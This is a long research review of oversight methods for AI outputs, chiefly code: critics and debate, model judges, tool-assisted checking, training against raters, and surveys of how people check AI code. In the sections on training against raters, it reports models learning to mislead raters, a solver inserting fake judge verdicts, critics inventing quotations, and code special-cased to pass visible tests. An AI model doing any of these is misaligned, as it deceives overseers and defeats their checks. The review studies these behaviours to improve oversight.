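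Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, checked the sample inputs and one trivial case, made a table of check marks and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived the minimum itself, traced the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues note that the judge did not need to be an expert at programming contests to do this. A lay rater could also add 3 + 1 + 1, but would need to see what the program returned.

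An objection can help the judge even if the critic drops it, as happened with one grid puzzle. The consultant described its answer as four copies of the input grid, two of them mirrored, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, confirmed that the cells matched this description. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared more than once, then dropped the point. The judge returned to it, found that the worked examples each contained the input only once, and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells.

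The failure came from the gpt-oss pair. The problem asks how many points on a grid to block for a given number *n*, and for *n* = 0 the answer is 1. The proposer's program ended like this:

```python
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

The second line doubles `m` while it is smaller than `n`. If `n` is 0, `m` stays at 1 and the program prints 4. The critic warned that the program gave the wrong output for 0, although it thought the output was 0, not 4. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence. Running the program once with `n` set to 0 would have shown that the critic was right to object, but that both it and the judge were wrong about the output.

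### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues conclude from the five pairs that debate helps only if two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. Being better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, because the critic was in all five pairs. Second, the judge must check the critic's objection rather than simply accept or dismiss it.

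To measure the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had done so for at least 94% of its correct verdicts in every format. For the gpt-oss judge, the share was 82% after consultancy, but only 31% after a debate and 16% after the critic's first message alone. No person has yet checked a sample of these reviews, but reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

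The two conditions are plausible, but the five pairs can't separate their effects, because both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss critic classified answers slightly less accurately than the judge, so even a judge that adopted all of its verdicts would have gained nothing. The lack of checking may therefore not be why debate failed there.

It is also unclear how much the judges' checking contributed in the successful pairs. Their scores after a debate were within three points of the critic's own, as they would be if the judges had simply copied its verdicts. The transcripts suggest that the judges did more than copy. But a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly, and these experiments did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

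A lay rater will usually meet the first condition when judging code, since almost any current model judges code better than someone who can't read it. The second condition is harder to meet unless the objection comes with an output.

### Judges that already know the answer

The best available test of models as stand-ins for human raters is a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which showed the same kind of debate to people and to models. Claude Opus 4.5 again argued both sides of disputes about little-known science and technology. People became more accurate after reading these debates, but most of the model judges did not.

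| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041).

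The models' high starting scores explain part of the contrast with people, who began near 50%. A judge that is already right nine times out of ten has little room to improve, and a persuasive argument for the wrong side could overturn many of its correct answers. High starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma started lowest among these models and its score fell most. It may have been too weak to follow the arguments, as Kenton and colleagues supposed of an earlier Gemma model.

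To make the AI judges more like misinformed people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a general belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. When the belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. A model told what to believe may keep the belief because it is following instructions, which would make it a poor substitute for a person who is mistaken.

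Combining people's votes improved their accuracy, but combining the votes of several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven copies did no better than three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When seven judges running on a mix of models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, but three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach agreement.

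A negative result with model judges is therefore weak evidence that a form of help will fail with people. Positive results may not carry over to people either. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' debater-judge pairs, both models came from the same developer, and a judge may follow arguments from a related model more easily than a person would.

### Telling a valid objection from an invalid one

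A judge can do well by copying a good critic, so researchers need to test separately whether it can recognise a bad critique. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,199 review comments on changes to well-known Python projects, of which 764 are technically correct and 435 are not. Only 65 of the incorrect comments are reviewers' real mistakes. The researchers made the other 370 by altering correct comments, for example by changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used", naming a different function, or attaching the comment to the wrong part of the code.

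The model judges could search the project's files and run commands. On a test set of 229 valid and 130 invalid comments, they accepted nearly everything:

| Judge | Valid comments recognised | Invalid comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.7% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 87.8% | 2.3% |

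A judge that accepted every comment would have been right 63.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 67.1% and GPT-5.5 reached 65.5%. The scoring was lenient, because Pan and colleagues also gave credit when a judge corrected the error in a comment and then approved the corrected version.

The altered comments may overstate how readily the models would accept a real critic's mistakes. A reader who finds a sensible comment attached to the wrong line may assume the placement is a slip and judge the comment on its content. A complaint that imports are used is a mistake few critics would make. But the result fits Tufano and colleagues' experiment, in which developers kept most of GPT-4's points.

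Training improved how the judges checked comments. Pan and colleagues had a stronger model, which knew the right verdicts, suggest what Qwen3-Coder-30B should look up next. For instance, Qwen was about to dismiss a comment about an unused import because it had opened the version of the file from before the change, which contained no such import. The stronger model suggested looking at the change itself. After training on such suggestions, Qwen caught 37.7% of the invalid comments and recognised 98.7% of the valid ones. This is a large improvement, though it still missed most of the invalid comments.

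A judge can reach a correct verdict without understanding what was wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) presents five datasets of long answers in which experts marked the errors. The subjects include medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers asked models first whether an answer was flawed and then what the flaw was. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether an answer was flawed, but worse at naming the flaw.

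The programming data include arguments about whether a program is correct. The best model judged whether an argument reached the right verdict on the program with an F1 score of 97%. When the verdict was wrong, or right for the wrong reasons, the model identified the argument's flaw in 77% of cases, but in only 40% of cases where the verdict was right for the wrong reasons. Individual experts did worse, at 60% and 26%. Some of these failures reflect disagreement about how to describe a flaw, since even experts often described flaws differently. Still, an argument with a correct conclusion seems to attract less scrutiny, and this will not show up in experiments that score only the final verdict.

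Recchia and colleagues also suggest using the datasets to choose judges. A debate experiment needs a judge that is clearly weaker than the debaters on the task, and the models' ranking varied by subject. Llama 3.3 70B was often weak enough to judge.

### Judges that can run code or search the web

If judges fail because they don't check answers, tools that do the checking should help. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The judge picked the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The system first chose which tools suited the answers. One tool split an answer into separate factual claims and searched the web for each, another ran code, and a third used code to check calculations. The judge saw the tools' findings before deciding.

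| Task | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | Large gain, for example from 38% to 72% |
| Long factual answers | Gain of 2 to 18 points with GPT-4o, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Short factual answers | Gain |
| Hard school mathematics | Mixed; about 56% right with the tools |
| Simple programming problems | Loss of up to 9 points |

The gain on hard programming problems is partly due to a very poor starting point. Without tools, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance. GPT-4 wrote the wrong programs and the correct ones came from the original dataset, so the judges may have preferred the style of a related model. Running the programs gave them evidence that did not depend on style. Even with this evidence, they chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of cases.

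On simple problems, the judges were already right more than 97% of the time, so the tools could barely improve their accuracy and could introduce errors. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-running step added noise. The code tool could also write its own tests, and some of these may have expected the wrong output.

For long factual answers, better instructions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the ground truth almost as much as the tools did. It agreed 63% of the time when asked only to pick the better text, and 78% when longer instructions had it write its own answer first. With the tools, it agreed 81% of the time under the first instructions and 80% under the longer ones. Non-experts judging the same pairs agreed 77% of the time, excluding pairs they called ties. The researchers had planted the factual errors, so errors that a model makes naturally may be harder or easier to find.

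On the hard mathematics problems, the judge with the longer instructions and no tools beat every version with tools. In a word problem, the mistake is often in the choice of what to calculate, and a program that repeats the calculation will not reveal that mistake. On another mathematics dataset, however, using tools improved on that judge's results.

The largest gain came on the hard programming problems, which are the closest parallel in these experiments to giving a rater test cases. The judges in Pan and colleagues' benchmark also had tools, but they had to choose what to look up, and they missed most of the invalid comments. Tools seem to help much less if nothing prompts the judge to use them on the doubtful point.

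## What happens when models are trained to satisfy the rater

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model that wrote the answers had never adapted to the help that raters would get. But if a developer trains a model by rewarding every answer that an assisted rater accepts, the model gradually stops making the mistakes that the help exposes and may keep making the others.

Training can make a test much less informative if the model learns to handle that kind of input without fixing its other faults. In the earlier example of 100 right and 100 wrong programs, a well-chosen input caught 80 of the wrong ones, so a program that passed had an 83% chance of being right. Suppose that after training, the input catches only 20 of the 100 wrong programs. The other 80 now pass along with the 100 right ones, so a program that passes has only a 56% chance of being right.

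### Programs and arguments that raters wrongly approved

Wen and colleagues measured this effect with human raters in 2024. They first watched students check code. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, and rewarded it whenever a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, meaning the two that most of its earlier programs had passed. This reward imitated the students fairly well, since its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. The students' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness.

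In a second experiment, Llama 2, also with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could consult the story but had only three minutes.

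| | Programs | Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 14.3 points | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Raters' error rate | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. Carelessness can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on these programs, although with such a small group the increase is only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

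Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen. On one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and students could easily find its error. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the students wrote. The code also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so the students had to rely more on their tests.

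Obvious slips became rarer too. In one problem, a program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue of customers paying with notes of 25, 50 and 100 roubles. Raters caught the earlier program because one line checked the two previous customers even when there were none. The later program had no such line and passed all five of a rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

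The arguments about stories changed in a similar way. Before training, the model often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout, using invented statistics or selective quotations. Training can remove the self-contradictions that helped readers in Si and colleagues' study spot wrong explanations, without improving the answer.

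### Missing text in the training data

The results on stories are weaker evidence than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the set-up. They explain in their full account, on ICLR Blogposts, that neither reward model saw the story, so each scored arguments without any means of checking them. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, so the model could learn to sound convincing but had no way to learn to answer most questions correctly.

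Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, so their result does not show how often people would accept the improved model's remaining mistakes.

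Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, such as checked quotations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on the verdicts of someone who can't check the answer than about RLHF in general.

This criticism applies less to the result on programs, because the reward came from running real tests. Still, the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have held back correctness and encouraged dense code. A control experiment suggests that the reward also mattered. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. If the control used the same limits, they alone can't explain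 why raters did so much worse after the model was trained on easy tests.

### Who chooses the tests

These findings do not apply directly to test cases that software selects for a rater. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote only a few tests each, and the training reward used the easiest tests available. APEL, the software that Zhong and colleagues tested with non-programmers, looks for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. It does this after the model has written the programs, so the model can't tailor them to a particular input.

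A model could still learn to get past such software. If all its drafts of the pets query match on first names, no table will make their results differ, and the shared fault will earn a reward. A fault that shows up only in a table too large for a person to read would also go unnoticed. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of people who judge inputs chosen in this way. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiments were tiny by current standards, and a stronger model might actually solve more of the problems or find more ways around the tests.

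The risk is greater if the model that wrote the program also chooses its tests. For the pets query, it could offer three tables in which no two students share a first name. The query's output would be correct for all three, so a rater who checked them accurately would still approve a faulty query. Coding models that can see the tests in advance can exploit them even more directly, by writing special cases that pass every visible test without solving the task.

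Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that training one model to write both programs and tests leads to trivial tests, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. They therefore train two models with opposing goals. The coder earns more when its program passes more tests, and the tester earns more when the program fails. The tester can read the program and aim at its particular weaknesses. When a problem first comes up, the tester's reward is

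½ × (share of its tests that are valid) + ½ × (1 − share of tests that the program passes).

A valid test runs without error, doesn't repeat another test, and has the correct expected output. A set of five valid tests earns 0.5 if the program passes them all and 0.7 if it fails two. The software also saves tests that earlier programs failed and reuses them, so that old faults don't return unnoticed.

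With Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method produced coders as good as or better than those trained on human-written tests. Tests can stay useful under training if somebody keeps looking for new ones. However, Wang and colleagues had a reference solution to supply the correct outputs for every problem. If a lay rater supplied them instead, the tester could also earn rewards by finding inputs for which the rater gives the wrong output, such as the missing-number list in the TiCoder experiment.

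### Debaters trained to win

Prose can't be run on new inputs as code can, but an opponent can play a similar role by attacking whatever the model has learned to say. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. The ordinary version was too easily swayed, agreeing with a lone consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time.

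At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, whether or not the side was right. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this stage of training, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more convincing when trained on the judge's confidence, but the judge became no more accurate.

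After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that fall was barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit some weaknesses particular to the training judge.

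Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared four arrangements, averaging over all stages of training:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and the results averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the case for both answers, and debates with only one round worked just as well. Training with an opponent may help because an empty speech looks worse next to one with evidence. The four-point gain is modest, and it depended on an information gap that quotations could fill. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the training could improve the arguments but not the answers.

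### A critic trained alongside the solver

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, and the same model also criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes were in favour, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline was the same training without a critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

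To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Write *RA* and *RR* for the numbers of right answers accepted and rejected, and *WA* and *WR* for the numbers of wrong ones accepted and rejected. Then

MCC = (*RA* × *WR* − *WA* × *RR*) / √((*RA* + *WA*)(*RA* + *RR*)(*WR* + *WA*)(*WR* + *RR*)).

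A judge that rejects 10 of 20 wrong answers and 10 of 80 right ones scores (70 × 10 − 10 × 10) / 1,600, or 0.375.

Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily during training. The judge approved more and more solutions, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The two-point lead at the peak is small, and the stability matters more in practice because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

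In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A human rater would probably notice a solution that contains its own favourable verdict, so some of what the critic prevented may work only on AI judges.

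The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions were not enough. The critic often confirmed them early in training, but it got no reward for doing so, and by late in training it rarely did.

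When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution or accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver rebut the critic then kept the judge reliable for longer and improved accuracy. Rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with untrained models, whose critics made few false objections in the pairs where debate helped. A developer who drops rebuttals because of such results may need them again once training has changed the critic.

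Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen3-30B played both solver and critic, and the judge in the main run was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Debate training raised the solver's accuracy to a level between those reached by training without a critic and training on the true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic harshly criticized everything. In four-turn debates, the critic learned to call a solution apparently correct at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still kept improving. A judge that rejects too much can still help train a model, as long as right answers fare better than wrong ones. These findings come from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

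One possible remedy is to reward the critic for accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues tried with a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change. Recognizing that an answer is wrong is therefore not enough to make a critic useful, as Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries.

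### A counterexample with the wrong expected output

A critique that contains a test case should be harder to fake, at least if the judge checks it. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, examined such critiques in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and calculated what would happen if the judge's favourite of up to 20 were always chosen. This imitates the pressure of training at lower cost, without training a model. On ten programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the loss.

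Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to help on five of the ten problems. On those, the stronger critiques were better at working out a numerical counterexample. One faulty program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For the smallest star with two arms, which has only a centre and two tips, the formula gives 6. A winning critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being right.

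The correct answer is 5. The walker reaches the first tip in one step. From there, every two steps take it back to the centre and out again, with an even chance of reaching the other tip, so it needs four more steps on average. The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but the critic's expected output was also wrong. Because the program outputs 6, any other number would have counted against it equally well. A critic rewarded for winning could also give a wrong expected output for a correct program, and running the program would show only that its output differs from the critic's number.

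### Where people have judged the trained models

The studies that test whether each kind of help still works when models are trained to satisfy the rater used different raters, and those on debate used only AI judges.

| What training rewarded | Result | Who judged the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a few easy tests | Raters accepted many more wrong programs | Ten students |
| A convincing argument, scored without the story | Raters accepted many more wrong answers | 35 readers |
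| Passing tests aimed at the program's faults | Programs at least as good as with human-written tests | Nobody; software ran the tests |
| Winning a debate about a story | Judge slightly more accurate | AI models |
| A solution that survives a trained critic | Judge reliable for longer | An AI model |
| A good simulated outcome | Better shopping advice than with immediate ratings | 200 people |

Explanations have been tested this way only once, on a small scale. Kenton and colleagues asked the solver to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should make it easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. No opponent challenged the steps, and the judge was again an AI model.

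Nobody has yet repeated the debate experiments with human judges after training the debaters. The results could be better, since Carro and colleagues found that debates between untrained debaters helped people but not most of the AI judges they tried. But a critic trained against people would learn what convinces people, which could make the results worse.

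## How people check AI work when no aid is assigned

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what kind of help each rater would get, but in everyday work, people who receive code from an AI choose how to check it.

### What researchers report doing

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts written in July and August 2025 for a survey of researchers who write code for their own work. Each respondent described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 40% were student research assistants. Their median programming experience was six years, so most could run a program and read at least some of it.

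To sort the answers into categories, all three researchers coded the same 50 accounts in two rounds and settled their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. O'Brien then coded the rest alone. They counted only checks that a respondent explicitly mentioned, and took "I tested it" to mean running the code unless the account referred to a test suite. The percentages below are shares of the 506 accounts with enough detail to code, and an account could mention several checks.

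| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other picture | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

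These figures probably understate what people did. For example, if someone mentioned only looking at a plot, the researchers did not count that person as having run the code, although producing the plot required running it. More experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners.

### Why a program that runs may still be wrong

O'Brien and colleagues defined "running the code" as seeing whether it runs without an error. The pets query passes this check on every table, because matching students by first name is valid SQL.

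As models get better at writing code that doesn't crash, a clean run becomes weaker evidence that a program is right. Suppose that 100 of 200 programs are right and 20 of the wrong ones crash. Of the 180 that run, 100 are right, so a clean run raises the probability that a program is right from 50% to 56%. If only five of the wrong programs crash, a clean run raises it to just 51%.

People relied on this check alone most often when debugging, in 31 of 88 accounts. A clean run is more informative there because it shows the original error message has gone. But an AI can also remove the message by skipping the records that caused it. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts whether people had accepted small repairs or changes that affected their science.

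Some respondents did much more. One made two small data files whose correct results were easy to work out and ran the program on them, which amounts to writing test cases. Others compared the output with a published result or a hand calculation. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish such checks from running the code or asking the same AI to explain it, because these checks bring in evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

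Respondents also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was higher among people who had more confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) or in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). People may partly rely on trust in the AI instead of checking its work, or they may have left some checks out of their short answers.

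Nobody examined the respondents' code, so the survey can't show which checks led to correct verdicts. People also choose checks to suit the task. If people who only run the code tend to have easier tasks, they could be right more often than people who read every line, even if reading is the better check. A check's popularity doesn't show how well it works either. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources made people more accurate, although most participants never opened one.

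### Judging a program by the map it draws

In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people make interactive maps. Two thirds were data journalists. Nine were near-novices, most with two years' experience or less in JavaScript, the language the maps required. Many of them were expert map-makers, so they knew what a good map looks like but could not fully check the code behind it.

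Each of the 18 participants tried to reproduce three published maps, using a different tool for each. The tools were GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, which wrote code from a description; cartokit, which has menus and sliders that change the map and the program together; and a version of cartokit that also accepted written requests. Everyone succeeded with both versions of cartokit, typically in five to seven minutes. With Copilot, only nine succeeded within the 30 minutes allowed, including four near-novices.

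With all three tools, participants judged the program mainly by looking at the map. More than half of them could not do this at some point because Copilot gave them code that displayed nothing, for instance because it referred to a column that did not exist in the data. The near-novices could tell Copilot that the map was missing, rephrase their request, or ask it to find its mistake, but these attempts usually failed. Copilot sometimes summarized its changes and gave instructions for finding the fault, but participants largely ignored both. The study doesn't show whether following the instructions would have helped.

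Explanations can also be useless to people who do read them. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined 18 public accounts of people trying to correct an AI's work, 13 of them about building software. One woman with no coding knowledge kept pasting error messages back into the tool because she could not use its explanations of its fixes. Developer friends also reviewed her code. She passed their advice to use descriptive class names on to the tool, which carried it out. But when they commented that the styling was "inlined", she could not work out where the problem was and did nothing about it.

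This suggests that a critique can help a lay person who doesn't understand it, if it works as an instruction to the AI. Another author with very little development skill told the AI to supply a test with its fix, and this resolved a fault that repeated corrections had not fixed. These are single cases that people chose to publish, so they show what can happen but not how often.

### Errors that a picture hides

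A journalist with 15 years of JavaScript experience asked the combined version of cartokit to colour a map by the Democrats' lead in the 2024 election, but GPT-5 coloured it by the total number of votes. The map looked plausible and the journalist didn't notice the mistake, although it also appeared in the code and the menu settings.

A correct program can also produce output that looks wrong. A near-novice made a map with circles that were supposed to vary in size with counties' access to broadband, but they all seemed to be the same size. After reading the code, the participant concluded that the scaling was as intended and that most counties probably had middling values. Someone who could not read the code might have rejected the program.

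Mistakes made before a chart is drawn are especially hard to see. Suppose a school wants a bar chart of how many students in each year own both a cat and a dog, and the program matches students by first name. It might count a cat owner and a dog owner who share a name as one student with both pets. One bar would then be too high by one, but the chart would look normal. A live display of the program's values, like the one Ferdowsi and colleagues tested, would help only if the viewer noticed that the program had combined two students.

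A picture also leaves out parts of a program that have no immediate visible effect. In one of Sato's cases, a beginner asked an AI to add an email service to an application. The AI also added a second login system, which conflicted with the existing one, and she eventually had to rebuild the project. She could not have found the second system without reading the code.

Many of the researchers surveyed trusted pictures, and one described a plot as "literally visually validated". Respondents were more confident about evaluating the AI's work when it made a plot (4.32 out of 5) than when it did other tasks (4.07). This confidence is reasonable if the AI changed only the colours or the thickness of a line, since the picture then shows everything that matters.

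### Votes cast after running both programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people compare programs by using them. A user asks for a program, two anonymous models each write one, and the site runs both. The user can click through a web page or play a game before voting for one of the programs, a tie, or neither. The site shows the results only when both programs have finished running, so that a faster model gains no advantage. It opened in February 2025 with ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Within five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations, and the researchers analysed 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the programs had run.

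In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, people interacted with a program for 30 seconds or less, and in 5.5% they did so for more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough to see whether a page loads and its buttons respond, but it leaves little time to try unusual inputs.

To check the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the users about as often (80.4% and 86.0% of the time) as they agreed with each other (83.2%). But the programmers also judged by using the programs, for at most ten minutes each time, so they may have missed the same hidden faults as the users.

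The votes also reflect more than correctness. One user tested an event planner by entering an event, then complained that the design was boring and asked for more emojis. A program with a subtle fault could win such a comparison because its page is attractive.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. But no comparison group voted after only reading the code, so the effect on people's preferences is unknown. They did make this comparison with 15 AI judges, which predicted whether users preferred one program, the other or neither. Thirteen predicted the votes better when they also saw the results of running the code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, improved from 56.7% to 62.3%. One of the two judges that did not improve fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

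The users had seen the programs run before voting, so judges that saw the results had more of the information the users had when they voted. Better predictions therefore don't prove that the votes were more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 17 points on requests for diagrams but only 6 on problem-solving tasks, perhaps because a wrong number can look as good as a right one.

The site's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes on written answers to coding questions, and 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, an automatic benchmark of Python tasks. These figures are imprecise because they cover at most ten models, and the tasks differed. But they don't suggest that letting people run programs makes their preferences match automatic test results.

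### Screenshots, recordings and test logs as evidence

A coding agent can run a program and give a reviewer a record of what happened. The closest large study of such evidence, *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (Hao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), looks at pull requests written by people. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that others review before accepting. The study compared 891 accepted requests that included an image or video with 1,782 that did not, matched by project, type and size.

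Requests with visual evidence received 43% more review comments than those without. A larger share of their comments were about how the program looked or behaved (6.4%, compared with 3.3%), and more of the requests were followed by fixes to what users see (4.7%, compared with 1.2%). The total time to acceptance did not differ significantly. People attach screenshots mainly when a change affects what users see, so these requests would probably have attracted more such comments anyway, though the screenshots may also have helped reviewers notice visual faults.

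Agents wrote only 0.3% of the requests with visual evidence, too few for Hao and colleagues to analyse separately. Reviewers of an agent's work also face the problem that the person who requested the change may never have seen it run.

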